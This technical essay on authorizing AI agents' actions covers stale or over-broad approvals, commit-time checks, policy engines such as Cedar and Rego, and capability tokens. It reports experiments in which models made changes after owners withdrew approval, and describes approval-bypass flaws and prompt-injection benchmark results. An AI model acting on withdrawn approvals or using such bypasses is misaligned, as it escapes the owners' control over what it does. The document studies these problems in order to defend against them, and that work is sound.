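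The generated policy is still a model's interpretation of the request. A company could show the policy to the user before the work starts, at least for payments and deletions. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them.

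## Past approvals

A user who reads a plan and approves it has answered one question at one moment. Software often stores the answer so that it doesn't have to ask again, and the stored "yes" can later permit things the user never considered. Suppose the owner of orders_copy agrees on Monday that Priya's agent may delete the table. Her approval can reach too far in four ways:

- *It covers a different action.* The agent asks to delete orders, and the software accepts the approval for orders_copy.
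- *It outlives the facts behind it.* On Tuesday a colleague moves some customer records into orders_copy. On Wednesday the agent deletes them along with the table.
- *It survives its own withdrawal.* The owner changes her mind, but the deletion is already in a queue, and nothing checks the approval again before it runs.
- *Another caller inherits it.* A second agent connects to the same database tool. The tool remembers that somebody approved the deletion and doesn't check who is calling.

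An approval for the wrong table is wrong however quickly the agent acts. New records or a change of mind cause trouble only if they come between the check and the deletion. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result.

### The cached login in sudo

Reusing a past approval can be reasonable. On Unix and Linux, administrators run privileged commands through the sudo program, which normally asks for their password first. It then doesn't ask again for a few minutes (five by default, fifteen on some Linux distributions), so someone who installs three programs in a row types the password only once.

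The cached login belongs to one user and normally to one terminal session. It expires automatically, and the user can cancel it with a single command. The administrator can change the time limit or set it to zero. The cached login only lets the user skip the password. Before every command, sudo still checks the administrator's rules about who may run what, so it refuses a forbidden command even if the user has just entered the correct password. These limits are all in the documentation and configuration, which makes the cached login a declared property.

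sudo still assumes that every command in that terminal session comes from the person who typed the password. An agent that runs commands in the same session could break this assumption by using the cached login for a command the user never saw. It is safer to run the agent under a separate account that can't use sudo at all.

### Seventeen flaws in three products

Agent software has often stored approvals less carefully. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals that were applied too broadly. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor and two concern Claude Code. The developers have fixed all 17 flaws. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something such as a script or a policy had changed, and the product still relied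 on the old approval.

One of the 12 came from OpenClaw's "allow-always" option. Some commands exist only to start other commands. For example, "timeout" runs a program and stops it if it takes too long. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) explains that when a user chose "allow-always" for such a command, OpenClaw could record the outer command without the program inside it. So a user who allowed one harmless program under "timeout" could have allowed others too. OpenClaw now records the inner program, and fails closed if it can't safely identify it.

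That record was still too broad. According to another advisory in the collection, an approval for one exact command also covered the same program with different arguments until OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.8.1. The arguments of a delete command include the file to delete, so they matter as much as the program. In two more of the 12, one in Cursor and one in OpenClaw, the approval screen left out some of the arguments, so users approved arguments they could not see.

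GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a caller get approval to run a script, rewrite the script, and then run the new version, because the text of the command, "sh ./script.sh", was still the same. OpenClaw's first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied the approval to the script's contents, but only for shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found that scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, could still be changed after approval. A second fix on 9 March covered those.

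Cursor had a similar problem. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), a user might approve a harmless MCP server listed in a file in a shared code repository. A collaborator could then replace the command in that entry, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

None of the 17 is purely a case of an approval that still works after being withdrawn. The closest is GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), in which OpenClaw queued actions for other devices and didn't check them again on delivery. If the operator tightened the rules while an action was waiting, the action could still run under the old ones. Santos-Grueiro also points to a plainer example from 2024, in which Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, let users rerun a script after an administrator had revoked its approval.

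Trust in a folder, like approval of a command, can carry over to something the user never approved. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it runs commands specified in the folder's settings. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* describes how a malicious repository could include a file that pointed to a folder the user already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the question and run the repository's commands.

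These advisories can't show how common such flaws are. OpenClaw had received hundreds of advisories within months, so it was likely to dominate any collection. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, but excluded forged approvals and actions that ran without approval. The advisories are more useful for showing a pattern in the repairs, since each fix made the product check one fact it had not checked before.

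### Five conditions at the moment of action

Adding checks one at a time leaves any forgotten fact unchecked until someone else discovers it. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general condition called *commit-time authorization*. The *commit point* is the last moment at which a system can still stop an action, such as just before a database deletes a table. At that moment, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action. The table applies the condition's five clauses to Priya's agent.

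| Clause | What must be true at the commit point | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with the right to approve this action has done so and hasn't withdrawn it | The owner withdrew her approval an hour ago |
| Current premises | The facts that the approval relied on still hold | Somebody has added customer records to the table |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The backup that the owner asked for is still running |
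| Exact binding | The request matches the approved action in full | The command names orders instead of orders_copy |
| Eligible path | The run that sends the request may still act | Priya cancelled the clean-up, but a helper agent is still working |

Every policy has to require a grant and a binding, while the other three clauses apply where the policy declares them. If c is the action and 𝒞 is the set of justifications on offer, the core of the rule is:

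permit c only if some J in 𝒞 satisfies Live(J, c) ∧ Current(J) ∧ Ready(J) ∧ Bound(J, c) ∧ Eligible(J).

The word "some" lets an action go ahead when one approval has gone stale, as long as another still covers it. But all five clauses must hold for the same J.

For example, suppose an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42, which gets a new version number after every edit. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7, and an edit then moves it to version 8. A second person reads version 8 and gives approval 4. That person later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

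| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still live? | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version? | No | Yes |

If a program checks the facts separately, it first looks for a live approval and finds approval 3, then looks for an approval of version 8 and finds approval 4. Both facts are true and nobody has forged anything, so the program permits the change. But approval 3 was for an older ticket and approval 4 no longer counts, so the program has combined them into an approval that nobody gave. It checks that each clause has some justification that satisfies it (∀ clause ∃J), when it should check that one justification satisfies every clause (∃J ∀ clause).

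Santos-Grueiro prevents this by checking that each piece of evidence is labeled with the justification it belongs to. In a test version without that check, the pooled evidence was enough to change a ticket. Pooling has so far appeared only in purpose-built examples, and none of the 17 advisories involved it. It could plausibly happen by accident where one service stores approvals and another tracks versions.

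Even after a correct check, the agent may also delete the table without approval if the owner withdraws it just after the check. The check and the change therefore have to happen as a single step, which a database can do by locking the record. Santos-Grueiro tested this timing problem with separate approval and ticket services. A program that reread both services before writing still changed the ticket in all 15 runs in which the approval disappeared after the reread.

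With two services, neither can lock the other's records. In CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived permit for the exact action. The policy's owner can't recall a permit once it is issued. If the permit lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the agent can use it for up to τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. With a ten-second permit, the agent could still act on a withdrawn approval for about ten seconds, but the owner knows that limit in advance and can shorten it.

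### When approval changes during a task

A capable model might notice on its own that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that required lasting changes to test services. The system prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions it depended on, still held. After the agent's first step of preparing or writing the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

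Each task ran with two alterations, so every model had 36 changed runs in each of three set-ups. In these set-ups, the agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorized, on services that had no check of their own.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
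|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity filter, so its results come from a selected subset.

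The results without a signal make the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs no tool could have revealed the alteration, and a model that finished its work therefore acted without authority. In the other 14, the model could have discovered the alteration by rereading the record. GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

Notices helped every model. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with notices occurred because it sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it. GPT checked the status after the alteration in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet in only 12.

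When the services applied the commit-time condition themselves, no unauthorized changes went through, but this was guaranteed because the services and the scoring used the same rule. With these stricter services, each model had 42 runs in which there was still a permitted way to finish, such as completing a missing step. GPT found such a way in 30 of these runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

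Notices can't help if the agent never gets a chance to read them. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but then runs the call without checking anything again. Santos-Grueiro had the ticket's owner change something while calls were waiting. All 28 waiting writes then went through without authority, compared with none in matching runs with a commit-time check. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the write, so better training would have made no difference. After the refusals, the four models other than Qwen always read the ticket again before acting, and made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

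A test with the coding agent OpenHands had a similar result. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed old bugs in a Python library and then tried to publish the code to production, after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the release service checked only the state of the code, all 12 attempts succeeded. When it also checked approval, none did. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent published to staging instead, for which it had a separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves.

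All 12 unauthorized releases passed their software tests, which check whether code works, not whether anyone agreed to publish it. Benchmarks for agents can have the same gap. τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, scores them by comparing the shop's database with the expected result. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks, added an account permission that the owner could revoke, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. The five models completed the task without permission in 13 of 15 runs, and the official scorer gave full credit each time. The scorer wasn't designed to check for this permission because the original tasks didn't include it. But a company that chose a model by its score wouldn't learn whether the model respects a withdrawn approval.

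### What the check costs and whom it trusts

Compared with a simpler authorizer, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision, and on average less than one millisecond to a complete process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The simpler authorizer received the same evidence and used the same single-use permits, so the comparison measures only the time added by CommitGate's more detailed evidence. The added time would be greater for a service that currently checks nothing, but an agent usually waits far longer for its model to write the next tool call.

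Records that many agents edit at once are a bigger problem. When 16 workers each had a permit to change the same ticket, only the first succeeded. Its change gave the ticket a new version, so the other 15 failed, and longer permits didn't help.

The guarantee also depends on several trusted parts. The services that supply approvals and version numbers must report them accurately and never reuse an approval's identifier. The policy must name every fact that matters, and all protected changes must pass through a service that checks and writes in one step. The agent, its prompt and anything it reads don't have to be trusted. A proof-checking program confirmed Santos-Grueiro's argument for a mathematical model, but not for the actual software. In one test, the component that looks up current facts reported false ones. The first check then passed in all three test systems, and every change that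 went through was unauthorized.

### Approvals that another caller inherits

MCP servers often hold the credentials for an outside service and use them on behalf of any program that calls them. Suppose a server for the messaging service Slack signs in once with a powerful token and uses that token for every later call. This is harmless while only Dana's agent can reach the server, but any other program that can reach it can read and post messages under the same account without signing in.

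Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this *caller identity confusion* and found servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing that worked this way. They examined 6,137 MCP servers from two public collections and classed 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused. They obtained the figure with a program that works in three stages:

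1. It reads the server's source code and finds the points at which an incoming tool call starts to run.
2. It follows the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for a check that applies to the current call.
3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without an authorization prompt or error, the program concludes that earlier authorization is enough to use the tool.

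In a sample of 100 projects, the program found a little over 90% of the cases of authorization it should have detected, with a false positive rate of 4% to 5%. Errors of that size wouldn't change the overall result, and what the 46.4% includes matters more.

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose stored result covers later calls | 242 |
| A check during use that relies on remembered state or covers only part of the access | 1,639 |

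The numbers add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must have more than one problem. A server with no check has no earlier approval for anyone to inherit, and only 242 servers, about 4% of the total, clearly stored one. Some of the 1,639 probably belong with them, but 46.4% overestimates the share with inherited approvals. The breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those, the insecure share would be about 53%.

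The study also doesn't show how many of these servers a stranger could reach. Huang and colleagues analysed code and ran servers on their own machines, and some MCP servers run as a local process that serves only one application. Their separate look at 87 popular MCP projects is easier to interpret. Eight had authentication flaws that could let a remote attacker run commands on the server.

Huang and colleagues recommend that a server create a separate session for each connection, tie the token and the caller's identity to that session, and check every tool call against it. Their sample code compares the client's name with a stored one, but this check works only if the server has authenticated the client's name.

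The MCP specification warns about a similar problem with consent under OAuth. Some MCP servers connect many clients to one outside service under a single identifier, the server's own. Suppose Dana agrees on the service's consent page that her agent may read her files through such a server. The service stores a cookie in her browser so that she isn't asked again. If a stranger registers another client with the MCP server and gets Dana to open a link, the service may skip the consent page because the cookie is present and the identifier is the same. The stranger's client could then obtain access to her files.

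Dana consented, but only for her own agent. The outside service can't distinguish the two clients, so the specification requires the MCP server to record which clients each user has approved and to prompt Dana to approve any new client before sending her to the outside service.

### When "always allow" is a standing approval

Asking people every time would avoid relying on risky old approvals, but people who see too many prompts stop reading them, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggested. A new approval provides little protection if the person giving it has stopped paying attention.

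In commit-time authorization, software compares each action with the stored approval, and a person needs to answer only if no valid approval covers the action. How often that happens depends largely on how narrowly the policy defines the relevant facts. Santos-Grueiro tested nine harmless situations, such as somebody replacing an approval for an unrelated action. All nine actions went through when each approval depended only on facts about its own action, but all nine failed when approvals depended on counters for the whole service, and in practice somebody would have had to approve them again.

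The LangChain tests had a milder version of this problem. The policy tied each approval to the ticket's version number, so even an edit to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. This caused three or four unnecessary refusals for each model. Tying the approval to only the relevant fields would avoid these refusals, but someone would have to identify those fields, and a mistake could let a stale approval through.

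An "always allow" button can be a good way to reduce prompts if it creates a *standing approval*, a recorded rule that permits a stated class of future actions. Santos-Grueiro accepts such a rule as a live grant if the system derives permission for each exact action from a recorded scope that covers the action's full input. Suppose the owner of a live database has to approve deleting yesterday's export table every night. She could instead record a rule that, until the end of the year, the clean-up agent may delete a table that the nightly export created, once the next export has finished.

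The recorded scope has to include everything that changes what the action does. OpenClaw 2026.8.1 fixed three reusable approvals that were too broad. One omitted the command's arguments, another omitted the folder in which the command ran, and the third omitted the device involved in a file transfer. The owner's rule should identify export tables from the database's own records, because if it relied on names that start with "export", anyone who could rename a table could bring it under the rule.

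An expiry date ends approvals that everyone has forgotten. The owner may change jobs, or the export may start to include data that she would want to withhold. A limit of a few minutes, like sudo's, would be useless for a nightly job, and a year may be too long for a table that changes often. When the approval expires, the owner has to make one more decision, and she can review the whole rule then.

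She also needs a way to revoke the rule, and revoking it must affect work already under way. If she revokes it in the afternoon, a deletion the agent queued at lunchtime should fail. Removing the rule from a settings page but leaving queued actions alone would repeat OpenClaw's mistake.

Finally, the enforcement point has to check each deletion against the rule as it happens. On a normal night, it confirms that the rule is still in force, that the export created this table and that the next export has finished. The owner receives no prompt. If the export failed, the agent can't delete the older copy. If the agent asks to delete orders, the rule doesn't apply and the enforcement point asks the owner. She might see a few questions a year, so she is more likely to read them.

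Some "always allow" approvals can't meet these conditions. If the owner can't be more specific than "delete whatever the clean-up needs", the enforcement point has nothing to compare with the next request, and the agent decides for itself what the approval covers. It is then safer to ask her about each deletion, at least until she has seen enough of them to tell what they have in common.

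## Enforcing the rule and testing for hidden inputs

A standing approval only helps if some program compares every deletion with it. Many applications put access checks in their own code, among the lines that fetch records and build pages. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, list three drawbacks of this: programmers can easily leave out a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, auditors have to read the application's code to find out who may do what, and changing a permission means changing the application. These checks can also read everything the application can, including hostnames, headers and prompts, so only the programmers' discipline keeps those signals out of the decision.

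Cedar is a language for writing access policies separately from the application. Amazon developed it, uses it in its cloud services and publishes it as open source. An application replaces its own checks with one call to Cedar's engine, which receives only what the application passes in.

### The engine's input

A Cedar request has four parts. When Priya's agent asks to delete a table, they contain the following:

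- The *principal* is the agent, identified by the credential that the company issued to its harness.
- The *action* is deleting a table.
- The *resource* is the table, under its permanent identifier.
- The *context* holds facts about this one request: the person the agent works for, the task, and whether the table's owner has approved the deletion.

The application also supplies an *entity store*, which holds longer-lasting facts about people, agents and tables, such as a table's environment label. A *schema* lists the types of all these values. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes the schema as fixing the vocabulary that policies may use. The company's schema might look like this:

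```
entity Team;
entity Person in [Team];
entity Agent;
entity Table { deleters: Team, environment?: String };
action DeleteTable appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Table],
  context: { person: Person, task: String, ownerApproved: Bool }
};
```

The question mark makes the environment label optional, because many of the company's older tables have none. The schema doesn't include a hostname, so Cedar's *validator*, which checks policies against the schema, rejects any policy that refers to one. The policy itself needs two rules:

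```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"data-helper",
  action == Action::"DeleteTable",
  resource
) when {
  context.task == "clean-up" &&
  context.person in resource.deleters
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"DeleteTable",
  resource
) unless {
  (resource has environment && resource.environment == "test") ||
  context.ownerApproved
};
```

Together, the two rules make up the company's policy for deletions. The first covers the agent, the task and the person's own rights, and the second requires the owner's approval for any table without a test label.

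Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it denies everything when there are no rules. Because "forbid" overrides "permit", the second rule still requires owners' approval to delete live tables, even if a colleague later writes a careless rule that lets another agent delete anything.

Cedar's rules can't open files, contact other servers or read the clock. If a rule depends on the time or an agent's history, the application has to supply that information in the context. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar keeps no state between requests, which limits its use for agents whose permissions depend on earlier steps. To imitate Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, the application would have to keep its own record and pass in a value such as "has read protected data". This is extra work, but it means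 somebody has to declare the value.

### What Cedar's proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They proved that Cedar always denies a request when a "forbid" rule applies, never allows one unless a "permit" rule applies, and never leaves out an applicable rule when it skips irrelevant ones. The engine is also deterministic, so the same request, entity store and policies always produce the same decision. The engine by itself therefore satisfies the rule against implicit authority.

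The engine that companies run is a separate Rust program, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. Its developers give the same random inputs to the program and the model and compare the answers. By 2024 this had exposed nearly two dozen bugs.

Other tools prove facts about a particular policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service that lets people view their own photos and anyone's public ones. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, the last of which forbids access to private photos. The new rules look equivalent, but owners can no longer view their own private photos. The analysis translates both versions into formulas, compares them for every possible request, and reports that the new version is less permissive. Ordinary tests would find the mistake only if someone thought to test whether owners can view their own private photos.

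*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that five such analyses are correct. The analyses check whether a policy denies everything or allows everything, whether two policies are equivalent or don't overlap, and whether one policy allows everything another does. On eight sample applications, a typical query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the applications. The guarantees assume that the solver is correct and that the entity store is complete and well formed.

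Priya's company could use one of these analyses to prove that every deletion its policies allow involves either a test label or an approval. The proof would cover all possible requests, but it would take the values in each request as given. If a developer's function has already turned the hostname test-orders into the label "test", the proof still holds, but the agent deletes live orders.

### How hidden inputs return

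The harness can reintroduce an undeclared signal under a declared name, for example by filling in ownerApproved from a field of the model's tool call. The schema can check that the value is true or false, but not who chose it. The enforcement point should therefore build the whole request itself and take each value from its stated source.

Some engines can also collect inputs on their own. Rego, the language of the popular engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), has built-in functions that read the current time, contact web servers, and read the engine's environment variables, which often contain passwords. A policy could use http.send, the web request function described in OPA's *HTTP* documentation, to ask an approval service whether a deletion is approved. However, the policy's author can let OPA reuse the response in later decisions, and one setting overrides the service's limit on how long the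 response stays valid. OPA could then keep using a stored "approved" response after the approval has ended.

If the web request fails, http.send returns an undefined value by default. A rule that allows deletions after approval then doesn't apply, which is safe. But a rule that denies deletions when the service reports a problem doesn't apply either, so a network failure could remove that prohibition.

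Spacelift, whose customers write Rego policies for its software, disabled http.send and the functions for the current time and the runtime environment to keep policies "functionally pure". There are also security reasons to do this. CNCF's *Open Policy Agent best practices for a secure deployment* (2025) warns that malicious policies could use such functions to leak credentials. GitLab's *Minder does not sandbox http.send in Rego programs* describes how Minder users could fetch pages through its server, possibly including pages behind a firewall that they couldn't reach themselves, which made the server a confused deputy. Without these functions, the application has to fetch the data before each decision, even if the policy doesn't need it.

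Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports that Rego failed tests for undefined values, non-deterministic functions and network functions. The report is weak evidence for ranking the engines because Teleport paid for the tests, its own product was one of the four compared, many of the results are predictions, and the testers discourage such comparisons. Rego also failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000, so some results may be noise. One predicted failure for Cedar is more convincing because Cedar's developers describe the same behavior.

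*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. This is safe for a "permit" rule but may not be for a "forbid" rule. Suppose the company's schema wrongly declared that every table has an environment label, and the second rule read the label without checking that it existed. For an unlabelled table, the second rule would cause an error, Cedar would ignore it, and the first rule would permit the deletion. Validation wouldn't prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that the data will match the schema. According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar validates policies only when somebody creates or updates them.

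If the schema declares the label optional, the validator makes the author check that it exists before reading it, but the author can still choose an unsafe result for when the label is missing. The table shows the decisions for a request that satisfies the first rule but lacks the owner's approval.

| Second rule | Test label | Live label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid unless the label exists and is "test" | Permit | Deny | Deny |
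| Forbid if the label exists and is "live" | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Forbid unless the label is "test", without checking that it exists | Permit | Deny | Permit, because of the error |

The company can protect itself further by repeating the condition in the "permit" rule, where an error leads to a denial. Rego policies need similar care. Kosli's *Rego policy* documentation says to always give "allow" a default value, because Kosli's software treats an undefined "allow" as an error, not a denial.

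Finally, an engine can't stop an action that never reaches it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the enforcement point's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. If the company guards only the deletion tool, the agent may be able to delete the table with a general tool for database commands or with a password it finds in a file. The database should therefore accept deletions only from the enforcement point's account. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policies and the services' secrets on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to read or change them. It also denies any tool that the policy doesn't list. But a developer could still add a debugging switch that skips the engine, and analyzing the policy wouldn't reveal it.

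### Changing the signals and keeping the properties

Testers can use the formal rule to find such shortcuts. They keep a request's declared properties fixed, change the undeclared signals and check that the decision stays the same every time.

Suppose the tester gives each of the five signals two values. In Priya's case, 0 could stand for an ordinary value. For the hostname, 1 could stand for test-orders, for the user agent the name of a maintenance script, and for the model the name of one that the company trusts. For the prompt, it could stand for a sentence claiming the owner's approval, and for past approvals a remembered "yes" for another table. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Six are enough to cover every pair of values:

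| Variant | Hostname | User agent | Model identity | Prompt text | Past approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1, so these variants would expose a shortcut that depends on one signal or a pair. They can miss a shortcut that depends on three, because three signals have eight combinations and there are only six rows. For example, forgotten code might skip the approval check only if the hostname starts with "test-", the request comes from the maintenance script, and the prompt mentions an approval. No row has a 1 in all three of those columns, so the test would pass, but the full set of 32 variants would expose the shortcut.

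An engine usually answers quickly enough for a company to run all 32 variants of each request. The smaller set makes more sense if each variant has to start a fresh harness and database, because 200 base requests would need 1,200 runs instead of 6,400.

The test has to cover the whole path to the decision. To find the company's mistake, the tester has to leave the inventory label at "live" and connect under a different hostname, instead of passing "live" directly to the engine.

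The base requests should include many that the policy denies, because a hidden signal could turn those denials into permissions. The tester should replay a recorded tool call, because a model given a different prompt may write a different call and so change a declared property. Each variant should start from a clean state, or an approval stored during one run may affect the next. If the company uses a filter under the narrowing rule, a variant may turn a permission into a denial but never the reverse.

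Two values can't represent every possible hostname or user agent, so this test can prove that a hidden input exists but can't rule one out. The D-Link routers would have passed unless the tester had happened to send the one secret value. Programmers should therefore also search the code for every place where it reads a header, a hostname or an environment variable.

### Logs that can replay a decision

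A log can help find hidden inputs after a system goes live. For every decision, it should record the full request, the facts used from the entity store, the result, and the versions of the policy, schema and engine. Cedar also returns any errors and a list of the rules that determined the decision, by identifier. If no rule applied, the list is empty, so an auditor can distinguish a denial by default from an explicit prohibition. The errors would reveal a "forbid" rule that Cedar ignored.

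An auditor can later give the recorded inputs to the same versions of the policy and engine. If the answer is different, something outside the log affected the decision. This test might expose a policy that reads the current time. The company can also replay last month's requests under a proposed policy to see which decisions would change.

Replay wouldn't expose the hostname function, because the log would contain the label "test" and the engine would give the same answer again. The log must also record where each value came from. An entry such as "environment: test, from hostname" would then conflict with the company's own list of sources, where the inventory is the source for that value. Undeclared signals can help investigators, but the company should keep them in a separate part of the log that the engine can't read. Because the log records people's work in detail, it needs its own access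 rules and a date for deleting old entries.

### Macaroons

With a policy engine, a server records the caller's right to act, and the request states only what the caller wants. Authority can instead travel with the request, as in Hardy's solution for the compiler. *Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the server that issued them.

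Suppose Priya's agent wants a helper agent to delete one table.

1. The database server has a secret key K. It gives Priya's agent a token with the identifier id and the tag t₀ = MAC(K, id), where MAC stands for a message authentication code.
2. Priya's agent adds the condition c₁, "only orders_copy", and replaces the tag with t₁ = MAC(t₀, c₁). It sends this token to the helper.
3. The helper can add a condition c₂, such as "before 5 p.m.", and replace the tag with t₂ = MAC(t₁, c₂).
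4. The server uses K to recalculate the tags in order. It accepts the request only if the last tag matches and every condition holds.

To remove c₁, the helper would need t₀, which it can't compute from t₁. Since every condition must hold, adding one can only narrow the right. But a thief who copies the token can use it for anything its conditions allow. A condition also protects only as well as the server can check it. For example, "only from the maintenance script" would add little if the server checked it by reading the user agent.

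### AgentCap

AgentCap combines tokens with a policy engine and is designed for agents that use MCP tools (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, 2026).

1. The agent proposes a payment and declares an intent, such as "pay_bill".
2. The policy engine checks that the agent is in good standing, that the policy lists the tool and allows this intent, and that the agent has completed any required earlier step, such as reading the balance. It also checks that the agent doesn't hold another permission that the policy forbids in combination with this one.
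3. The engine checks the provenance of sensitive inputs. If the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a note on an old transaction, the engine refuses.
4. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for this agent, session, action and resource. In the sample banking policy, it lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
5. A separate gateway verifies the token, confirms that nobody has revoked it, and forwards the call to the tool.

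The model chooses the declared intent, so a misled agent can declare one from the permitted list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore don't treat the declared intent as evidence of good behavior. The provenance check probably protects better against planted text. The signed fields don't include the recipient, and the sample policy's resource is "bank_account/transfers", so the system depends on its own trusted software to present the same payment that the engine checked.

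Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, and on InjecAgent, another collection of tasks with planted instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | 73.61% and 74.88% |
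| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0% | 75.68% and 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | 74.10% and 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0% | 72.96% and 65.37% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an input that the policy didn't protect or a source that it hadn't marked as untrusted.

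Without attacks, GPT-4o agents completed 78.35% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent. The comparison gave AgentCap an advantage, because its designers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent had to generate a policy for each task as it ran. AgentCap's designers fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules for particular attacks, but a company can't read its users' requests in advance. They also ran each test only once, using the benchmarks' existing attacks, so the zeros don't show how AgentCap would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

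The checks themselves are fast. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it 79.9, or about 0.15 milliseconds together.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score t for each agent. It starts at 0.8, and the score changes after each call:

- after a refused or suspicious call, t becomes 0.7t;
- after a normal call, t becomes t + 0.01(1 − t).

The agent loses its write permissions after two bad calls in a row and is blocked completely after a third. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it can also obstruct legitimate work. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. One refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls before it could pay anything. A stranger whose planted text caused a single refusal could therefore delay the payment of Dana's bill.

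### Choosing between policies and tokens

The table compares a central policy engine with tokens like macaroons.

| | Central policy engine | Tokens that carry authority |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | A changed rule applies to the next request, unless something has stored an old decision | The server needs a list of cancelled tokens, or has to wait for them to expire |
| Delegation | Somebody has to record who may act for whom | A holder can pass on a narrower token directly |
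| Audit | The rules show who could act, and the log shows who did | The token shows its own limits, but copies may be hard to trace |
| Writing policy | Somebody writes rules for each kind of action | Somebody decides what each original token covers |

AgentCap revokes access faster because its gateway checks every token against current records. But the gateway has to be running and up to date before an agent can do anything, so the system loses some of the independence that makes tokens attractive. Its delegation is also less flexible than a macaroon's. When one agent passes a token to another, it can shorten the token's life, lower the number of calls and limit further delegation, but it can't change the action or the resource. For example, it can't restrict a token for transfers to transfers to Bob. AgentCap supports auditing well because the step that makes each decision also creates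 its log entry, and every token refers to that entry.

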